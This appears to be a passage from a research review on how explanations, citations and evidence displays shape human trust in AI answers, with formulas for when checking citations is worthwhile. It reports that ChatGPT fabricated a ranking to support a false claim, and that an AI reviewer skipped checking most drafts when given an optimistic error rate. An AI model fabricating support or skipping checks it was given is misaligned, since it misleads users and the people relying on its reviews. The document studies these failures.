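In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information. They gave 162 people AI-generated answers to questions about three wildlife conservation articles, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw an explanation written by a model.

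Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted an answer and how often they judged it correctly. If R is the share of right answers that people accepted and W is the share of wrong ones, then:

acceptance = 0.7R + 0.3W

accuracy = 0.7R + 0.3(1 − W)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives W = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. For the group with explanations, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%. The last two rows of the table come from this calculation, so they are approximate:

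| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |

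People with explanations accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people with passages, even though the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or confidence. Explanations were also the fastest to use, so someone comparing only accuracy, confidence and speed would choose them.

The explanations may have changed how readily people accepted answers more than how well they told right answers from wrong ones. From the group averages, d′, which measures that ability, is 1.97 for the full article, 1.87 for the passages and 1.83 for the explanations. These figures are rough, because a small error in a rate close to 100% changes d′ a lot. The distinction hardly matters to someone who needs to find the errors in a dataset, since people accepted most of the wrong answers.

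The result probably overstates the harm that explanations do in general. Irons and colleagues told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected instead. They told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Participants were relying on a check the model hadn't really been asked to make. An explanation from a model that had impartially checked the answer might have helped them. The experiment is a better guide to what happens when an assistant defends an answer it has already given.

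People who saw passages rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for people who had the full article. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a summary or a list. On these more complex answers, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with explanations, and accuracy with passages fell in between. On simple facts, such as a study's location, the three groups were about equally accurate.

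### Sources that contradict the answer

The best evidence that links to sources can help comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, with answers from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and the researchers recorded how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

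| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gap starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

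Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, a statistically significant difference. Even with links, people agreed with more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

When people had links, they opened at least one about a quarter of the time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them and 19.5% for people without links. Opening the sources probably helped, but people chose whether to do it, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

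The links were also better than many real citations. Theta's answers came from ChatGPT, but the researchers took the links from Perplexity, a separate AI search engine. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a page listed under a wrong answer would often have contradicted it. In a real system, the cited page may contain the same mistake as the answer. The experiment therefore tested whether accurate pages help readers, and it doesn't show whether citations to the pages a model used would. Kim and colleagues expect useless or broken links would not help and might make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

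In interviews before the experiment, 9 of 16 people thought ChatGPT's responses explained somewhat faithfully how it had reached its answers. One of them treated a citation as an explanation in itself because it implied "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Links that ChatGPT had nothing to do with could have given the same impression.

### Evidence that readers don't have to leave the page to see

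People look at evidence much more often when it is next to the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents in boxes that participants could open without leaving the task. The 208 participants judged whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research, and 64% opened both documents for every claim.

Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. This gap of nearly 38 points was about the same whether they saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, or neither. However, explanations made participants less likely to open all the documents. Without one, 83% did, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

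These results suggest that an explanation does less harm when the evidence is easy to reach. They can't show how much the documents helped, because every participant had access to them. The study also used only eight claims, and the researchers told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable.

The data-analysis experiments in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* found a much larger effect. In the second one, 90 people rated ten statements about visits to a shopping site, four of which were wrong. They saw either the statements alone, the statements with the code behind them, or citations that displayed the steps and results of the analysis. They rated accuracy from −3 to +3:

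| | Statements alone | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Reliability of the chatbot overall | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

People with citations were by far the best at telling right statements from wrong ones, but they gave the chatbot its lowest overall rating. That rating was reasonable, since 40% of its statements were wrong. A company that judged the designs by overall trust would have picked the code over the citations.

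However, besides linking to evidence, the citation display in this experiment used red to mark each wrong statement and its mismatch with that evidence. The experiment therefore mostly shows that people believe a correct warning. A real checking system would miss some errors and might mark them as correct, which could make people more likely to accept them. The code had no such markings but still helped people tell right statements from wrong ones.

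### Admitting that an answer has no source

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, also tested warnings, although they describe their experiment as one about explanations. They showed crowd workers two responses to the same query and asked which they trusted more, then showed the same pair with explanations and asked again. The experiment included 30 queries, 21 workers and 300 comparisons.

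Workers preferred the better response in 84 comparisons without explanations and 165 with them. In 69 comparisons, they switched from the weaker response to the better one. Explanations came in three forms, with 100 comparisons for each:

| Explanation | With the better response | With the weaker response | Switches to the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | A list of supporting passages | A warning that the response has "no traceable origin" | 23 |
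| Links for each statement | Passages linked to the statements they support | A warning that no verifiable references support the response | 27 |
| Coverage | A note that the response covers several aspects of the topic | A note that it covers only one aspect, with a missing topic | 19 |

In the first two rows, one response had sources and the other carried a warning that it had none. Workers might have switched because of the passages, the warning or both. In ordinary use, a weak answer usually comes with citations that look like any others, so the experiment is better evidence for disclosing a lack of sources than for providing citations.

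A "weaker" response could also be correct. For the first two kinds of explanation, the weaker responses came from model memory, which can be accurate. Workers who switched moved to a response they could check, but they didn't necessarily avoid an error.

The evidence is also weaker than the 300 comparisons suggest, because six workers made 180 of them. Everyone judged each pair twice, but no group made the second judgment without explanations, so some workers may have changed their minds because being asked again suggested that they should. Links for each statement produced the most switches, but only four more than a plain list of passages, and the two formats were tested on different queries.

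Some workers ignored sources for questions they saw as a matter of opinion. Others preferred the weaker response because its advice was clearer or more practical. Even with the explanations, workers did not prefer the better response in 135 of the 300 comparisons.

A confidence score is another way to show uncertainty, but people disagree about what it means. In Warren and colleagues' interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, people variously read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they wouldn't need to. A plain statement that the system found no source for a sentence leaves less room for misunderstanding.

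### Contradictions that readers can see

Readers sometimes catch a wrong answer because its explanation contradicts it. Kim's participants saw an answer from Theta that wrongly put more than two thirds of South America's population in Brazil. The explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. But the researchers didn't add the contradictions themselves, and the three questions where they occurred may have been easier for other reasons.

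Si and colleagues found something similar when they examined the reasons people gave for their judgements. People relied on a contradiction within the explanation in 40.7% of the cases where they judged correctly despite a wrong explanation. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about a politician's death and burial false and then gave details that confirmed it.

To bring out disagreement, Si and colleagues also showed people one explanation for each side of a claim. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims it got right. When asked to defend a false claim about a baseball manager, ChatGPT made up a ranking that supported it, and some readers believed it. Showing people both explanations worked no better than having them read the passages.

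### Choosing what to show

Quoted passages are the best-supported option here. They let readers judge the evidence without searching a long page, and in the experiments by Si's and Irons's teams, people accepted fewer wrong answers when shown passages than when shown explanations. But a search program chose those passages, and a model that chooses its own quotes may pick ones that don't support what it wrote. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tested answers to clinical questions, the best systems supported only about 75% of their claims with exact quotes that were sufficient on their own.

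Linking each statement to its source seems sensible because the reader can see which passage to check, but none of these experiments isolates the effect of these links. A fair test would use the same answer and sources and vary only whether the links appear beside each statement or together at the end.

Labeling statements that have no source could help readers a lot, as long as the system can identify those statements. A system that adds citations after writing an answer will usually find something to cite, so readers would see a link where there should have been a warning. Contradictions are worth highlighting when a program can find them, but a wrong answer can also be consistent.

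Most participants in these experiments were crowd workers who had agreed to judge answers. In the experiments by Si, Irons, Kim, and Warren and Shklovski, 22% to 50% of the AI's answers or verdicts were wrong. People who use a more accurate assistant for their own questions see fewer errors and may check less carefully, as the low rates of opening sources in ordinary search suggest. Like the experiments on trust, these experiments did not test citations to pages that are on topic but don't support the answer.

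## How accurate must citations be before readers can rely on them unchecked?

The accuracy readers need depends on how bad acting on a false claim would be compared with the trouble of opening the source. If it would be ten times as bad, a reader can reasonably skip the check when citations support more than 80% of claims. If it would be a thousand times as bad, the threshold rises to 99.8%. Both figures assume that half of the unsupported claims are true anyway.

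### The threshold for one claim

The threshold follows from four quantities:

- s is the share of cited claims that their sources support.
- u is the chance that an unsupported claim is true anyway.
- L is the loss from acting on a false claim.
- c is the cost of checking a claim, in the same units as L.

Suppose for now that every supported claim is true. A cited claim is then false only if its source doesn't support it (probability 1 − s) and it also isn't true for some other reason (probability 1 − u). A reader who never checks loses an average of (1 − s)(1 − u)L per claim, while a reader who always checks pays c. Skipping the check is cheaper when:

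(1 − s)(1 − u)L < c

Solving for s gives the threshold:

s > 1 − c / ((1 − u)L)

Suppose a check takes one minute and half of unsupported claims are false. Someone who gets a café's opening hours wrong might waste 10 minutes, so the threshold is 1 − 1/(0.5 × 10) = 0.80. An analyst who puts a wrong figure in a report might need 1,000 minutes, about two working days, to correct it, so the threshold is 1 − 1/(0.5 × 1,000) = 0.998.

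| Loss from a false claim | No unsupported claims are true | Half are true | Nine in ten are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cost of a check | 0.90 | 0.80 | Always skip |
| 100 times | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 times | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 |

Researchers rarely measure u, although it changes the threshold a lot. It probably differs between systems, since some of the research agents described earlier lost track of real sources while others invented statistics.

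A reader who knows a system's support rate can also work out the largest loss worth risking without a check, which is c / ((1 − s)(1 − u)). At the 89% that Xu and colleagues measured for Google's AI Overviews, skipping the check makes sense if the loss from a mistake would be less than about 18 times the effort of checking. At the corrected 57% for health questions, the limit is less than 5 times that effort.

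*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) derives a threshold of the same form for AI reasoning, and adds the option of rejecting an answer without checking it. Let w be the probability that an answer is right, as judged after a quick look. Let a be the harm from accepting a wrong answer and b the loss from rejecting a right one, both measured as multiples of the effort of a thorough check. The best policy is to accept the answer if w > 1 − 1/a, reject it if w < 1/b, and check it thoroughly otherwise. If a is 10 and b is 4, the reader should accept the answer when w is above 0.90 and reject it when w is below 0.25. The 0.90 matches the café example, because if 80% of claims have support and half of the rest are true anyway, 90% are true.

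### What if the sources are wrong?

The riskiest assumption is that supported claims are true. A claim can match its source and still be false because the source is wrong. Opening the cited page doesn't reveal these errors, so the threshold for opening it stays the same, but the reader's losses go up. Suppose the analyst uses a system in which 99.8% of citations support their claims, and 2% of the supported claims are false. The analyst then loses an average of about 20 minutes per citation to source errors, which better citations can't reduce, and 1 minute to unsupported claims.

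An independent source could reveal both kinds of error. If consulting one costs k and exposes every false claim, the reader can skip it when:

(s × e + (1 − s)(1 − u))L < k

Even with perfect citations, this requires e to be less than k/L. If a five-minute search could prevent a 1,000-minute loss, the sources have to be wrong less than 0.5% of the time. If they are wrong 2% of the time, no level of citation accuracy would justify skipping the search. In Google's health answers, citation support was almost unrelated to accuracy. Source errors were only part of the reason, but readers still shouldn't assume e is close to zero.

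Checking citations also can't reveal what an answer leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) gives the example of a legal draft that omits a controlling court decision. Nothing in the draft points to the missing case, so a lawyer can find it only by redoing the research.

### Who finds checking expensive?

The formula treats checking as a single action that takes a fixed amount of effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) more realistically treats checking as a matter of degree, where a quick look catches obvious errors and deeper checks, such as consulting an expert, take more effort.

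The time needed to check a citation also depends on the reader. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, interviewed 12 peer reviewers about how they check citations in research papers. One reviewer thought 90% of citations were impossible to verify without knowing the field well. If a check takes a reader without that knowledge 20 minutes instead of one, the accuracy threshold for a 1,000-minute loss falls from 0.998 to 0.96.

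Under this formula, the people who know least about a subject would accept the least accurate citations. That seems backwards, but the formula only compares the time spent checking a claim with the average time lost by not checking it. At 96% support, this reader loses an average of 20 minutes per unchecked claim, which may be more than the claim is worth, so they may be better off not using the claim.

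A reader who finds an unsupported claim may also need time r to replace it. The threshold then becomes 1 − c / ((1 − u)L − r). A two-minute search for a replacement lowers the café threshold from 0.80 to 0.67 but barely changes the threshold for the analyst's report.

Many people say they already adjust their checking to the stakes. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed ChatGPT users, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. 38% said they always verify its output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. A quarter said their checking depends on the likely consequences of an error. These are self-reports, and some who said they check everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically.

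### A whole answer

If each claim in an answer independently has probability s of being supported, the chance that all n claims are supported is sⁿ. At 89% support per claim, an answer with ten claims has only a 31% chance of being fully supported. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 99.5% support per claim.

| Claims in the answer | Chance that all have support, at 89% each | At 99% each | Support each claim needs for a 95% chance |
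|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 56% | 95% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 31% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 30 | 3% | 74% | 99.8% |

Real errors aren't independent, so the calculation is too pessimistic for the overviews that Xu and colleagues tested. These had about 13 claims each, and independence would predict that 22% were fully supported, but 42% were. Some overviews probably had several errors while others had none, and short overviews also raise the share that is fully supported.

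A longer answer doesn't necessarily need a higher threshold. If each false claim does its own harm, the losses and the cost of checking both grow with the number of claims, and the threshold for one claim still applies. In other cases, a single false claim ruins the whole answer, as an invented case can ruin a court filing. The reader then loses L only once, however many claims are false. Writing q for (1 − s)(1 − u), the chance that a claim is false, skipping all the checks is cheaper than doing all of them when:

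(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)L < nc

When q is small, the left side is close to nqL, so the threshold is almost the same as for a single claim. A longer answer is more likely to contain an error, but it also takes longer to check. If an answer has ten claims, each with an 89% chance of being supported, and half of unsupported claims are true, the reader can skip the checks when the loss is below about 23 checks, compared with 18 for a single claim.

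### How many citations does a test need?

Before relying on citations unchecked, a reader needs evidence that the system meets the threshold. If a random sample of about 300 citations contains no errors, the reader can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This is because, if 1% of the system's citations were bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n would be 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299.

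The general rule is that ruling out an error rate of q takes about 3/q clean checks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies it to the question of when people can stop reviewing AI work. For the thresholds above, with half of the unsupported claims being true, it gives these sample sizes:

| Loss from a false claim | Support needed | Clean citations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the cost of a check | 80% | 14 |
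| 100 times | 98% | 149 |
| 1,000 times | 99.8% | 1,497 |

An ordinary user could run the first of these tests but probably not the last. Someone who has opened 20 citations and found no errors can rule out only error rates above 14%. That is enough to rely on unchecked citations for café opening hours, but not for anything much more important.

Good systems can easily fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 299 citations in a row without a bad one. If the sample contains one bad citation, the tester needs about 470 citations in total to reach the same conclusion.

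The citations also have to come from independent answers, because errors in the same answer tend to occur together. If the correlation between citations in the same answer were 0.3, a tester who took ten from each answer would need roughly 3.7 times as many (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1,100 citations from 110 answers. Taking one citation from each of 300 answers avoids this increase.

An automatic judge is hard to use for this purpose. If it wrongly rejects just 1% of good citations, a perfect system has only a 5% chance of passing 299 in a row. A person would have to review every rejection, and some accepted citations too, in case the judge missed bad ones.

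A successful test result applies only to similar questions and to the version tested. Williams describes a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarize short documents and then uses it to draft arguments from many long documents. The earlier results are weak evidence of how well the tool will do the new task. Williams also points out that a model's performance can change while its version name stays the same.

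### Better citations, fewer checks

Suppose 20% of an assistant's citations are bad and readers check half of all citations. If they spot every bad citation they check, the bad citations they miss make up 10% of the total. A new version halves the error rate to 10%, but readers now check only a tenth of the citations because they rarely find anything wrong. They then miss bad citations amounting to 9% of the total, so halving the error rate has reduced the number of uncaught bad citations by only a tenth.

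If readers were careful to begin with, more errors can go uncaught after citations become more accurate. For example, if the error rate falls from 20% to 10% but readers go from checking 80% of citations to checking half, the share of citations that are wrong and uncaught rises from 4% to 5%.

A model by Lijo shows that checking less is often reasonable. In the model, a reader searches an AI draft for a single possible error. In one example, finding the error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the chance that the draft still contains the error is above 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%.

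If 10% of drafts contain an error, the reader should check each one for about 12 minutes; if 5% do, about 9 minutes is enough. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error when the reader stops. The more accurate system therefore saves more than three minutes per draft but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work. Those errors fall only when the system's error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point the reader should stop checking.

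Readers lose time when they overestimate a system's accuracy. In the same example, someone who thinks that 1% of drafts contain an error when 10% do saves about 12 minutes on the task but loses 33 minutes overall, because more errors get through. Someone who overestimates the error rate by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes. When a reader is unsure of a system's accuracy, it is therefore safer to check too much than too little.

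Lijo tested how overtrust affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts of financial briefs against company filings. In 40 drafts with a true error rate of 30%, the reviewer let no wrong figures through when told that rate. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of the 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified didn't help much. With the warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing in 26 of the 40 reviews.

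The prompt also specified the costs of a lookup and a missed error, so the reviewer may have only been calculating from those figures. The experiment doesn't show how people behave. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) warns in its discussion that optimistic accuracy figures can lead people to check less or stop checking, but this is not an experimental result.

People using ordinary AI search may already check so few citations that checking even fewer would make little difference. They open a cited source in about 1% of visits to a Google page with an AI Overview, so they would get nearly all the benefit of more accurate citations even if they stopped checking completely. Lawyers, doctors and others who now check a large share of citations could lose more of that benefit by checking less.

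### Published standards for citation accuracy

Few publications give a minimum accuracy. Liu and colleagues call the rates in their 2023 audit "unacceptably low", mainly because millions of people already used the products, but they don't say what rate would be acceptable.

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024), in *Search Engines in an AI Era*, do give figures. They watched 21 people use AI search engines, turned their complaints into eight measures, and divided the scores on each into three bands. Two of the measures concern support:

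| | Acceptable | Borderline | Problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations that support their statement | 90% or more | 50% to 90% | Under 50% |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Under 10% | 10% to 25% | 25% or more |

The researchers used participants' complaints to decide what to measure, but set the boundaries using their own judgement. They describe the boundaries as an attempt to balance practicality with high standards, and don't calculate them from the harm that bad citations cause. They expect the standards to rise, writing that 90% "may be sufficient now". Their written explanation gives acceptable accuracy as 80% to 90%, which is slightly looser than the table.

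If half of the unsupported claims are true, 90% citation accuracy justifies skipping a check only when a mistake is less of a burden than 20 checks. At 50% accuracy, the limit falls to 4 checks. An "acceptable" system might therefore be good enough for someone curious about a film's cast, but not for the analyst with two days of work at stake.

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same bands to research agents and newer search engines. In August 2025, none of the nine systems they tested reached 90% citation accuracy. Their judge model's verdicts correlated at only 0.62 with human labels, so a system near a boundary could easily be in the wrong band. They also report Gemini's accuracy as 50.3% in their table (the borderline band) but 40.3% in their text (the problematic band).

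### Duties to verify

Lawyers have a duty to check their work, and the rules don't name an accuracy level at which that duty ends. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, comes closest to setting such a level. Under the opinion, how much lawyers must verify AI output depends on the tool and the task, and they may check less if earlier experience with the tool gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

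Applying this properly requires knowing the tool's error rate on the task in question. Williams found that the rules and guidance for New York's courts repeatedly call for such figures, which mostly don't exist. The guidance often calls for lawyers and legal aid groups to run their own tests, but a pilot with a few dozen documents can't rule out an error rate of a few percent.

The opinion also suggests that tools designed for lawyers may need less checking. An article in the National Law Review calls this guidance wrong. The objection has some support, since Williams cites a study in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time.

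New York's newer rule, Part 161, took effect in June 2026 and contains a model rule that individual judges can adopt. The text in one administrative order, *AO 75 Artifical Intelligence* (2026), requires anyone who prepares a court paper with AI to "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains nothing fabricated. This duty does not depend on how accurate the tool is. It rests on the signer's responsibility, since a signature already certified that the paper contained no false statement of material fact.

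A strict duty to check that cited cases exist makes sense, because looking up a case takes little time and citing an invented one can lead to sanctions. Much of the harm also falls on clients and the court, so lawyers who considered only their own interests might check too little. Deciding whether a real case supports an argument takes much longer. Williams notes that reviewers can spot a fabricated citation but struggle to detect a misinterpretation. Checking everything thoroughly may use up the time that the AI saved, which Williams calls the "verification-value paradox".

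Not all lawyers check AI-written briefs, although *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now do so because the penalties for not checking outweigh the cost of checking. According to Williams, a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations has more than 2,293 entries. In one case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm had a written policy requiring independent verification.

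*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning* reports that physicians still review AI-generated text such as discharge summaries because patient safety is at stake. This practice doesn't establish a professional duty or an acceptable error rate. A single rate would be hard to choose because errors differ in how much harm they do. An outdated treatment threshold could leave a patient with hepatitis B untreated, while a wrong publication date in the same answer would probably do no harm.

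Peer reviewers have similarly little guidance. Fang and colleagues examined the reviewer guidelines of six computing conferences and found that only one encouraged reviewers to look up citations, without specifying which ones or how many. The reviewers they interviewed mostly checked citations behind a paper's central claims, such as the research gap it aimed to fill. One reviewer estimated that only three to five of a paper's hundred citations might really matter.
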